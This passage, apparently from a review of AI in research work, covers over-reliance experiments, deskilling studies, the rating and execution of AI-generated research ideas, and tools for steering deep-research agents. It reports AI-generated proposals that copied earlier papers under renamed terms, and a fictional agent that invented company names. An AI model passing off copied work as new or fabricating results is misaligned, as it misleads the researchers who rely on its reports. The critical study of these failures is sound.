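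To make the advice wrong, the researchers asked about details that online texts seldom mention and chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. In four of the five experiments, they showed participants the model's recorded answers. The fall in accuracy is therefore not an estimate of how an ordinary assistant would affect accuracy. More capable models answered several of the same questions correctly, and people who consulted one of them might well have scored higher than people working alone.

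Because "I don't know" never counts as a correct answer, replacing it with wrong guesses would not have changed people's accuracy. Accuracy fell by two thirds, so people must also have given up correct answers that they would have reached alone.

The 44% and 3% come from the experiment with the largest difference. Across the five experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI declined 17% to 44% of questions and people with AI declined 1% to 6%. The 17% comes from an experiment that also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged guessing. The size of the effect depends on the set-up, but people with AI declined fewer questions in all five experiments.

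Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had little way of knowing that. If the assistants they use at home are usually right, accepting this one's answers may have been reasonable, even though it turned out badly. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" equally rarely when the advice is usually correct. In that case, answering more often would be partly justified.

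Three of the experiments included paid conditions, in which participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were on average 73.5% confident, but only 17% of their answers were correct. Based on the averages, they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for paid participants without AI. Their mistake was overconfidence, since answering was sensible given how sure they were.

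Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. People asked for advice less often and got more answers right, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that higher rewards reduce over-reliance. But even when the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% without it.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, and here too participants almost stopped declining to answer. This matters for tools that put a generated summary above a list of search results, because readers who never asked for an answer may still lose the inclination to leave the question open.

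### What workers report about their own thinking

Laboratory tasks don't show how people behave in their jobs. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each example, they reported whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in the AI and in themselves, and whether the AI had made the thinking easier or harder.

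Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They reported it less often when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more often when they had more confidence in their own. They generally said thinking took less effort with AI. Their descriptions suggest that the work had moved from producing material to checking it and fitting it to their needs.

Unlike the trials, the survey covers a wide range of real work, but it cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Workers may trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought anyway. For example, someone who asks it to shorten an email will report high confidence and little critical thinking, and this is not a problem. Lee and colleagues also explained critical thinking to participants with examples before asking about it. This was necessary for clear answers, but it may have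 prompted participants to remember more of it.

Self-reported engagement can be a poor guide to learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, an article on AI and student writing, describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported higher cognitive engagement on a questionnaire than students who used traditional study methods, but did worse on a knowledge test.

The same article describes an experiment closer to literature work, in which participants researched a topic online with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT users reported less mental load, while search engine users appeared to engage with the subject in more depth. Using a search engine requires opening several pages, noticing where they conflict and combining the information. ChatGPT does most of this for its users, which saves effort but also removes the work through which they would have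 come to understand the subject.

In their free-text answers, 114 of Lee and colleagues' 319 participants mentioned comparing AI output with outside sources, but only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. More may have done either without mentioning it. For literature summaries, checking the cited sources is more important, because a claim can agree with everything the reader finds elsewhere and still misreport the paper it cites.

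### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can flag possible growths on the screen in real time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and looked only at procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

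A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and these doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without random assignment. The patients may have differed between the periods, particularly if the doctors used AI only for some kinds of case.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the difference was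 not significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reasons for the examination.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked unaided, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Unaided performance may drop while people are used to having help and recover after the help is permanently removed. If so, an assistant that is available only some of the time would be the worst arrangement. Many researchers work roughly this way, using AI for some papers and reading others themselves.

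The Norwegian result has other possible explanations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which suggests that they never relied on it much, so their unaided skill had little reason to decline. The inexperienced doctors did find more with it, but their phases of the trial spanned about two years, in which they would normally have improved. A stable rate could therefore mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in spotting them.

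Together, the two studies make permanent damage from a few months of use seem less likely than the Polish figures alone suggest, but neither is conclusive. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the decline (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

### When a lost skill matters

People have long handed mental work to tools, and others have long worried about it. As Lee and colleagues recall, Socrates objected to writing, the monk Trithemius to printing, and teachers of arithmetic to calculators. In each case people probably lost something, such as practice at memorising long texts, but few would now give up the tool to get it back. Testing people after taking their assistant away may be as irrelevant as testing accountants without their spreadsheets. A researcher who will have an assistant tomorrow has little reason to stay good at the things it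 does for her, and she can spend the hours she saves designing better studies.

Research on education also supports this objection. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 associate the use of language models with moderate to large gains in achievement, and with smaller gains in motivation and higher-order reasoning. The underlying studies vary widely in method and none follow students for years, but they make it hard to argue that AI harms learning in general. The damage in the trials by Liu and colleagues may be specific to an assistant that gives complete answers.

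The objection works well when the tool is reliable or when somebody else can check it. A calculator almost never gets a multiplication wrong, so its user loses little by forgetting long multiplication. An assistant that summarises papers does make mistakes, and a reader can't find them without some of the skills the assistant replaces. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's old observation that automating routine cases leaves the exceptions to people who no longer get the practice that would prepare them.

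Lenharo describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task and prompted half of them, chosen at random, to use an AI assistant. All of them could search the web and read instructions. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill they would need to review what the assistant writes. The sample was small and the quiz tested how well the engineers had learned something new, so the result is little evidence of any effect on skills they already had.

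The rule of thumb for when checking is worthwhile shows how this could get worse over time. In the earlier example, the assistant got 10% of its claims wrong and the reader found 80% of those errors, which left 2% of the claims wrong. If her skill declines until she finds only 60%, and nothing else changes, checking is still worth her time, but 4% of the claims are now wrong. Once she finds fewer than half, checking takes more time than it saves, and if she stops, the full 10% stay wrong. She may not notice the decline, because she cannot count the errors she misses.

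Having a second tool do the checking is a good defense of offloading where a dependable mechanical check exists, as it does for multiplication. The defense is less convincing when the task is to check whether a paper supports a sentence, since a second language model may misread the paper in the same way as the first.

Researchers can therefore safely lose some skills but not others. Our nap researcher can probably forget how to format a bibliography or copy sample sizes into a table. But she still needs to be able to notice that the children in a trial's control group also napped, because a summary may leave that out. Some interfaces try to preserve this kind of practice by making users reason before they see an answer.

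### Nobody has followed researchers for months

None of these studies followed researchers working in their own field over months. In the persistence trials, members of the public did school exercises for a quarter of an hour. Participants in the "I don't know" experiments answered film trivia questions. Lee and colleagues asked people in many occupations about their own work, but only once. The doctors are the closest match because they are experts who did their normal work for months. But spotting a polyp on a screen is a quick visual judgement, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to weighing an argument or choosing a research question.

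The effects may be smaller among researchers. They care far more about their results than an online participant cares about a fraction problem, and higher stakes reduced reliance in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Many researchers also have years of practice. But they would use the assistant for years instead of minutes, and Liu and colleagues worry that small effects could accumulate.

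A direct test would randomly assign doctoral students to use an AI assistant either freely or only for hints during their first year. At the end of the year, each student would review an unfamiliar paper without AI, and the researchers would count how many planted flaws the student found. The trial would need about 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the second fractions trial (d = 0.20). For an effect of 0.45, it would need about 80 per group, which a few large universities could recruit together.

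## Judging AI-generated research ideas: ratings, copying and results after execution

Judgments of a research idea can't be checked against a known answer, as they can when an experimenter plants flaws in a paper, because nobody knows yet how the proposed study will turn out. The idea may be old, the experiments may cost too much, or the method may not work. Discovering that an idea is old requires a literature search, and discovering that a method fails can take months.

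Carrying out a research idea is the only conclusive way to check it. This takes about as much time as it could save, so by the earlier rule of thumb it is never worth doing just as a check. People therefore rely on quicker checks, especially an expert's opinion of the written proposal. Three linked studies, all using language models from 2024, give reasons to doubt that opinion.

### Experts rated the AI ideas as more novel

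*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about prompting, or changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Each researcher had ten days to write one idea, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. The agent retrieved papers on seven topics, such as social bias and factual accuracy, and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. It then discarded near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Because writing style might give away an idea's source, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style.

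Seventy-nine reviewers, who did not know where each idea came from, wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, a significant difference whether the unit of analysis was the review, the idea or the reviewer. AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, but not significantly. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for AI ideas and 4.68 for human ideas.

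In a third set of proposals, one of the researchers picked the agent's best ideas by hand instead of using its ranking. These averaged 5.34 overall. Human selection seems to have helped, although only one person did the selecting.

The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The agent submitted only its highest-ranked proposals from about 200 distinct candidates per topic. Comparing the agent's top-ranked ideas with researchers' ordinary ones is a fair test for a user who just wants a good idea, but weak evidence that the model was more inventive than the researchers.

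The ratings were also unreliable. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared how each half sorted the best and worst ideas. Agreement was 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Agreement by the same measure was about 72% for submissions on language models to a major AI conference, whose reviewers see results. In a study of 63 researchers, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found only moderate consistency when the same person scored an unchanged idea again.

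Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an impractical idea could score well if it seemed new.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a randomly assigned idea, with 24 ideas coming from AI and 19 from humans. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing each idea's source.

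| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but these final differences were not significant when each idea was treated as one data point. So the AI ideas lost their lead, but the study doesn't establish that they were worse.

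Poor execution does not seem to explain the fall. People spent less time carrying out AI ideas than human ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers found both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score.

Cuts to the experiments explain only a little of why the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' after execution. The AI proposals tended to include expensive human evaluations, and in six cases the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring. None of the human ideas had a human evaluation replaced. One AI proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had excited a reviewer partly because native speakers would judge the results. After execution, another reviewer criticised the lack of manual evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further.

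More importantly, reviewers now had results. At the proposal stage they had often assumed a method would work, using phrases such as "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After execution, one reviewer noted that a method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also objected to missing comparisons with earlier methods and to high computing costs. A careful reader could have spotted some of these problems in the proposals, but the first reviewers had rarely mentioned them.

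Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so picking the proposals rated most exciting would not have been a good way to find the best projects. With only 24 AI ideas, the negative sign could be due to chance. The results also come from a single model and a field where experiments are quick; in slower fields, researchers would wait longer to learn that an idea had failed.

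### Searching for the original

An idea can also score well for novelty because the reviewers do not know the paper it resembles. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were copies and to look for the sources. Of these, 36 were proposals newly generated by a slightly reduced version of the agent in the first study, and the other 14 were examples that the developers of such systems had published.

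The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a step-by-step match with one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm. Those authors confirmed 12 documents, or 24%. Including cases in which the authors could not be reached, the total was 18, or 36%.

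One confirmed copy, a sample proposal from the first study, described a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. It matched a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the first study, who were scoring novelty rather than searching for a source, had not noticed.

The experts examined no human proposals, so the study can't show whether the 24% is higher than it would be for human researchers, who also reinvent published methods. Experts who presume copying may also find it too readily. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

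Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could detect such copying. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received a disguised proposal together with its source, each recognised 89% of the copies. When the models first had to find the source through an academic search engine, Claude's rate fell to 51% and GPT-4o's to 69%. OpenScholar, a literature search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies the researchers gave them.

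Finding the right paper is evidently harder than recognising a copy when given the paper. But every proposal in this test was a copy, so a checker that labelled everything a copy would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore does not measure how often the models would mislabel original ideas as copies.

Models tested more recently tend to err in the opposite direction, overrating novelty. In the benchmark *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly identified an idea in the "not novel" category, even when given the related papers. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges rated AI-generated research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions that real authors had pursued. A "novel" label from an idea generator is therefore weak evidence that the idea is new.

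A manual search is slow but probably worth the time. If a quarter of proposals are copies, a four-hour search finds the source for half of them, and each undetected copy wastes 103 hours, then searching avoids about 13 hours of wasted work per proposal on average.

### Results with 2026 models

These three studies used models now more than two years old, so their scores and copying rates are poor estimates for current models. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were proposals from six language models, and half were human-written papers from 2026 in four areas of computing.

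On a scale from 0 to 100, reviewers gave the AI proposals an average overall score of 39 and the human papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 points for expected success. These reviewers were much more sceptical of AI ideas than those in the 2024 study, who expected AI ideas to be about as effective as human ones.

The reviewers may have been too sceptical. In 86% of reviews of AI proposals, the reviewer guessed that a machine had written the document, so the blinding largely failed and prejudice could have lowered the scores. The human documents also described work that somebody had chosen to pursue and publish, while nobody had tried the AI proposals, so some gap in expected success is unsurprising.

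The averages also combine models with very different scores. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility and expected success. Each model contributed only about 16 proposals to the review. Most of the six models were small or openly downloadable, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

Zhong and colleagues also compared over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their methods and research plans. An unmatched proposal could be original, but reviewers rated the unmatched proposals lower on expected success than the matched ones (47 against 54), so they did not regard them as overlooked opportunities.

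In the more recent *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 ideas correlated with expert scores at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57). An AI rating may therefore now be a fair substitute for an expert's first impression, but the execution study shows that such impressions can reveal little about an idea's results.

### When many users receive similar ideas

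Even a good idea loses value if a hundred laboratories receive it in the same week. No single user can see this problem, and over-reliance rates do not capture it, because each user may have been right to accept the idea. Doshi and Hauser (2023), in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, demonstrated the effect with short stories, finding that AI ideas made individual writers' stories more creative but also more alike.

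The agent in the 2024 rating study generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. Newer models can still repeat themselves, though how much depends on the request. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each idea recurred in similar proposals from the same model, on a scale where 100 means no overlap. Human papers on machine learning systems scored 85. K2 Horizon, a large open model, scored 49 when given only the general area and 83 when each proposal was assigned a specific topic. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 when given only the area.

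A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supports the value of a specific request. It gave 26 models unsolved puzzles from scientists' own papers and asked for hypotheses. Older-style chat models produced hypotheses similar to one another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses as diverse as the human authors' own. Each puzzle came with detailed context, which may be why these models repeated themselves less than those that received only a research area. If so, scientists who bring ChatGPT their own question, as many in OpenAI's study did, should be less exposed to convergence than those who ask it what to work on.

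Ideas that vary in wording or topic can still share a blind spot. Bao and colleagues found that every model predicted no effect much less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. In about 91% of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. An assistant asked about naps and vocabulary would therefore seldom suggest that naps make no difference, a hypothesis our researcher may need to take seriously.

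Science at large shows signs of narrowing, but these are hard to attribute to generated ideas. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes an analysis of grant proposals from two large American universities between 2021 and 2025. Proposals with stronger signs of AI writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding from the National Institutes of Health, according to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026). They also resembled work the agency had already funded. However, applicants may have used AI only to polish the text, and those with conventional projects may have been more inclined to use it.

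Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 41 million papers that likewise links AI use to a narrower research focus. But the papers span four decades, which means much of the AI used in them is older than idea-generating chatbots.

### Which researchers would pursue an AI idea

Whether convergence matters also depends on who takes up the suggestions. Bao and colleagues collected usable ratings from 5,259 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The scientists were unusually well-informed judges because each rated hypotheses that models had generated from a puzzle in the scientist's own paper. They rated each hypothesis on its novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on their willingness to pursue it.

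Willingness was more than twice as strongly associated with probability as with novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. This preference is sensible on a limited budget, but it may lead users to discard a model's more unusual ideas.

Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although the most-cited scientists rated them about as novel, feasible and likely to be true as others did. Their reluctance could be a form of under-reliance, since it did not reflect a lower opinion of the ideas. It could also have little to do with AI, because established researchers usually have a queue of their own projects. The scientists rated no ideas from human colleagues for comparison. Willingness on a questionnaire is also weak evidence that a scientist would start a project.

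If junior researchers do take up more AI ideas, designers cannot assume that users know the related literature or can sense when an experiment will fail, so the tool will have to help them find out.

### What a user needs in order to judge an idea

A score for novelty or promise is little help in judging an idea, because the user can't tell what it is based on. A tool should first show the closest prior work. The copying tests suggest that checks most often fail by missing this work, so the tool should also search for the proposed method under other names. It should list the databases it searched, since the user may otherwise take an empty result as proof that the idea is new.

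The tool should then compare the idea with the closest papers, step by step, and state what differs. For the "resonance graph", this comparison would have shown almost no differences. The comparison should focus on the method, because a proposal can give an old method a new motivation.

Finally, the user needs the quickest test that could show the idea doesn't work. For the empathy method, that would have been a comparison with a one-line prompt on a small set of examples. If such a test takes 5 hours and catches half of the ideas that would fail, it saves time overall when more than about 10% of ideas would otherwise waste 103 hours each. AI ideas probably fail much more often than that.

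An idea-development tool such as IdeaSynth might propose that our nap researcher run a trial with bilingual children. It could also show her the closest existing trial, point out that it included only monolingual children, and suggest looking for a link between naps and vocabulary in existing data from bilingual families. If a large dataset shows no link, she has a good reason to reconsider before recruiting anyone. A pilot with a dozen children would be a worse test because it would often show no effect even if naps help, and she might then drop a good idea.

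## Keeping the user in control: a survey of research tools and the agents that followed

A researcher who learns that a generated idea closely matches an earlier paper still needs a way to change or reject the idea. Many designers therefore try to give users control over what the AI does and when. *The Design Space of Recent AI-assisted Research Tools* (Ye, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveys such tools and draws four recommendations from them. Developers have since applied similar ideas to deep-research agents, which work alone for much longer. These systems offer users many forms of control, but there is little evidence that users with more control catch more errors.

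### Thirteen tools and four recommendations

The survey team, most of them at the University of Toronto, looked for systems described in leading publications on human-computer interaction, mostly from 2022 to 2024. They left out software that only improves the style of a text and kept tools that help researchers develop ideas or make sense of their material. The first version of the survey covered eleven tools. The latest version, from April 2025, covers thirteen and recommends that designers:

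1. give users control, including the ability to edit, refine and reject what the AI produces;
2. support both divergent thinking (coming up with many possibilities) and convergent thinking (narrowing them down and organising them), and make clear which one the AI is helping with;
3. adapt to different tasks, ways of working and levels of expertise;
4. make output transparent and accurate, with ways to check it against its sources.

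The team arrived at these recommendations by discussing the tools among themselves and consulting an outside expert.

### Starting from the user's own highlights

One way to give users control is to let their reading determine what the AI works on. The PDF reader Threddy (Kang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) does this by collecting references from passages the user highlights and letting the user decide which papers belong together. Suppose our nap researcher highlights a sentence that cites five trials. Threddy finds the five references and shows their titles and short summaries in a sidebar. She removes any that look irrelevant, corrects extraction errors, and saves the rest as a "thread", a named group of papers on one line of research. The thread stays on screen when she opens the next paper, and Threddy recommends further papers that cite several of those she saved.

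Kang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergi*, automate more of the process:

1. The user highlights a passage that cites earlier work.
2. Synergi follows citation links two steps out from each cited paper, which can produce up to 5,000 candidates. It favours papers that other authors cite in similar words and that share references.
3. It takes the 30 top-ranked papers, extracts passages that discuss earlier work, and groups the relevant ones into a three-level outline.
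4. The language model GPT-4 labels each group in six words or fewer.
5. The user drags useful groups into her own outline, where she can rename, merge or delete them.

GPT-4 only writes short labels for passages that the user can read directly below them, so a wrong label is quick to spot. But the passages are mostly other authors' descriptions of the research. If three papers repeat the same misreading of a nap trial, Synergi could show three passages that agree, and our researcher would have to read the original trial report to find the mistake.

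Kang, Wu and colleagues tested Synergi with 12 junior researchers. Each spent 20 minutes outlining one assigned topic with Synergi and 20 minutes outlining another with a tool based on Threddy, in which they collected every passage themselves. Two experts rated these outlines and four that GPT-4 had written alone, without knowing how each was made. On a seven-point scale for helpfulness, outlines made with Synergi scored 1.6 points above GPT-4's and 2.6 points above those made with the Threddy-based tool.

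GPT-4 working alone scored a point higher than people who did everything by hand. When the experts rated how well the literature supported each thread, Synergi still came first, but the manual threads scored a point higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 had only the highlighted passage and the titles it cited, so its weak support is unsurprising. The short sessions also put the manual tool at a disadvantage, because collecting passages left little time to organise them. The experts rated helpfulness, relevance and support, but did not count factual errors.

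### Suggestions that stay hidden until requested

*SenseMate* (Overney, Saldías and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for beginners in qualitative analysis, which involves sorting passages from interviews or similar texts into themes. Suppose our researcher has interviewed parents about why their children stopped napping. She can assign a passage to a theme such as "nursery timetable" herself, or ask to see SenseMate's suggestion, which is hidden until then. She can click "View Reason" to highlight the phrases behind the suggestion, and accept or reject it.

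Most of the tools in the survey offer few ways to turn suggestions off, so Ye, Lee and colleagues single out SenseMate as an exception. Hiding a suggestion lets the user form her own view before comparing it with the AI's, but she may not do so. In most of the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it, and they still almost stopped saying "I don't know". A SenseMate user in a hurry could request a suggestion for every passage before reading it.

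The highlighted phrases are an example of the transparency the survey recommends. They are quick to check because they come from a passage already on the screen. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations that made checking this easy reduced over-reliance, and the highlights could do the same. However, they show only the evidence for the suggested theme. If a parent mentions both the nursery's timetable and a child who no longer seemed tired, highlighting the timetable could lead the user to overlook the other reason.

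### Developing ideas on a canvas

The recommendations about adaptability and kinds of thinking are easiest to see in tools that let users develop ideas on a canvas. In IdeaSynth, a user can start from the literature or from her own idea. The system breaks the idea into parts, which for a nap study might include the children's age and the vocabulary test. She asks for variations on these parts (divergent thinking), then chooses and combines the ones she prefers (convergent thinking).

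In CoQuest, an AI agent proposes research questions in a diagram, then proposes more based on the user's feedback. CoQuest has no predefined categories for the questions, so the user can pursue whichever one turns out to be interesting.

Ye, Lee and colleagues warn that too many new ideas can overwhelm a user, while narrowing down too early can stifle exploration. They criticise tools that support both broadening and narrowing, including Synergi, for giving users little control over the balance. A user mapping an unfamiliar field might want ten directions, but a month later want help only with organising the two she has chosen.

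Editing the parts of an idea on a canvas does not show the user whether the idea is new. The "resonance graph" proposal from the copying study could have gone through many rounds of this editing and still matched its source.

### Following a workflow or generating new directions

Ye, Lee and colleagues divide the tools into two broader groups. Some, such as Threddy and SenseMate, automate steps that researchers already do, using older techniques or models trained for one task. Others, such as CoQuest, IdeaSynth and Synergi, use general-purpose language models to propose content or directions that the user did not specify. The team expects future tools to combine the predictability of the older group with the variety of the newer one.

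The first group's output is easier to check, since a user can compare the references that Threddy extracts with the paragraph she highlighted.

But the split does not follow the underlying technology as closely as the survey suggests. CollabCoder, another surveyed tool, follows an established way of working and uses a language model to suggest labels for interview passages and structure a team's discussion of them. Synergi uses its language model for little more than writing labels. The risk of over-reliance probably depends more on the task designers give a model than on the kind of model they use.

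### Steering an agent during its search

Deep-research agents are harder to control because they do so much before the user sees a result. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai et al., 2025) notes that users typically wait 5 to 30 minutes for a report, and that early errors can affect everything that follows. If an agent interprets a question about naps as including night-time sleep, our researcher may not find out until she reads the finished report.

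Their own agent, Deep Cognition, lets users intervene earlier. It asks multiple-choice questions when a request is vague, then displays its reasoning and search terms as it works. Users can favour particular searches or websites, pause the agent to add a requirement, and edit the draft report.

One participant began by asking about interfaces that help people interpret language models used for writing. The participant answered questions about the audience and context, and gave the agent a dissertation to include. By the end, the participant wanted to know which fields the researchers in this area had moved into. This interest developed during the search, so the participant could hardly have included it in the original request.

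Thirteen graduate students each spent up to 30 minutes on a question of their own with Deep Cognition, and put the same question to agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. They rated each system from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Deep Cognition | Gemini | OpenAI | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| Real-time intervention | 4.69 | 3.77 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Ease of collaboration | 4.62 | 3.23 | 2.77 | 1.85 |
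| Report: coverage | 4.00 | 4.46 | 3.69 | 2.92 |
| Report: relevance | 3.77 | 4.62 | 4.08 | 3.62 |
| Report: helpfulness | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 2.69 |

Deep Cognition did best on control, partly because the researchers asked about features they had built into it, such as the pause button. Its reports were no better than Gemini's. Gemini averaged 4.30 across the six measures of report quality, and Deep Cognition averaged 4.10.

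Deep Cognition's reports averaged only 2.52 without any interaction, so the participants' involvement seems to have raised a weaker agent almost to the level of a stronger one. But the participants had spent up to half an hour shaping the Deep Cognition report, and may have rated it generously for that reason.

Ye, Cai and colleagues also ran a smaller test that measured correct answers, using 22 questions from a Chinese benchmark of difficult web searches. Deep Cognition working alone answered 9 correctly, the same number as Gemini and OpenAI's agent. The score was 10 when four people with middle-school-level knowledge used it, and 16 when four graduate-level participants did.

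This is better evidence for control than the ratings, and it suggests that a pause button mainly helps people who know when to press it. But each group had only four people, and no graduates answered the questions using an ordinary search engine. Some of the extra correct answers may have come from the graduates' own knowledge or searching skill rather than the controls.

### Tracing a claim back to its source

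Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began *InterDeepResearch* by watching eight frequent users of deep-research agents at work. "I can only watch helplessly", one of them said. The users complained that they couldn't see what the agent was reading, correct it when it went off course, or easily find the evidence behind a conclusion.

The resulting system has three linked views: a running commentary on the search, a diagram showing which earlier steps each step drew on, and the full text of each item found. The user can stop the agent at any point and redirect it. She can also select a sentence and click "Trace". A separate AI agent then looks for supporting evidence in the material the sentence drew on, and repeats the process until it reaches the original source.

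Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional recruiter, Alice, who is searching for start-up founders. She notices that many company pages return a "file not found" error, compares the companies' names with the official list, and discovers that the agent has invented them. She stops it and tells it to follow the list. Alice knew where to look because of the error messages, but readers of literature summaries usually have no such warning when a fluent paragraph contains an invented trial result.

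Fifteen frequent users then tried the system and rated it on five-point scales, giving it an average of 4.80 for showing the research process, 4.40 for steering and 4.33 for tracing. There was no comparison group. The team also measured accuracy on two benchmarks, where the system was competitive with leading agents. It ran those tests without users, so the results cannot show whether people's interventions made the answers more accurate.

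One participant was confident that the report was truthful because "I gradually built trust with the agent during our collaboration". A user may have good reason to trust an agent she has worked with, for instance if she has traced ten of its claims and found them all correct. But she may also come to trust it because it follows her instructions, which is little evidence that it reports its sources correctly. In that case, giving her more control could increase over-reliance.

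Tracing could reduce over-reliance by making claims easier to check, if it's fast and accurate. Three participants complained about long waits. By the earlier rule of thumb, checking an agent that is seldom wrong might not be worth even a minute's wait. The tracing agent can also misread a source, and the user still has to compare the passage it finds with the claim.

### Placing ideas on trade-off axes

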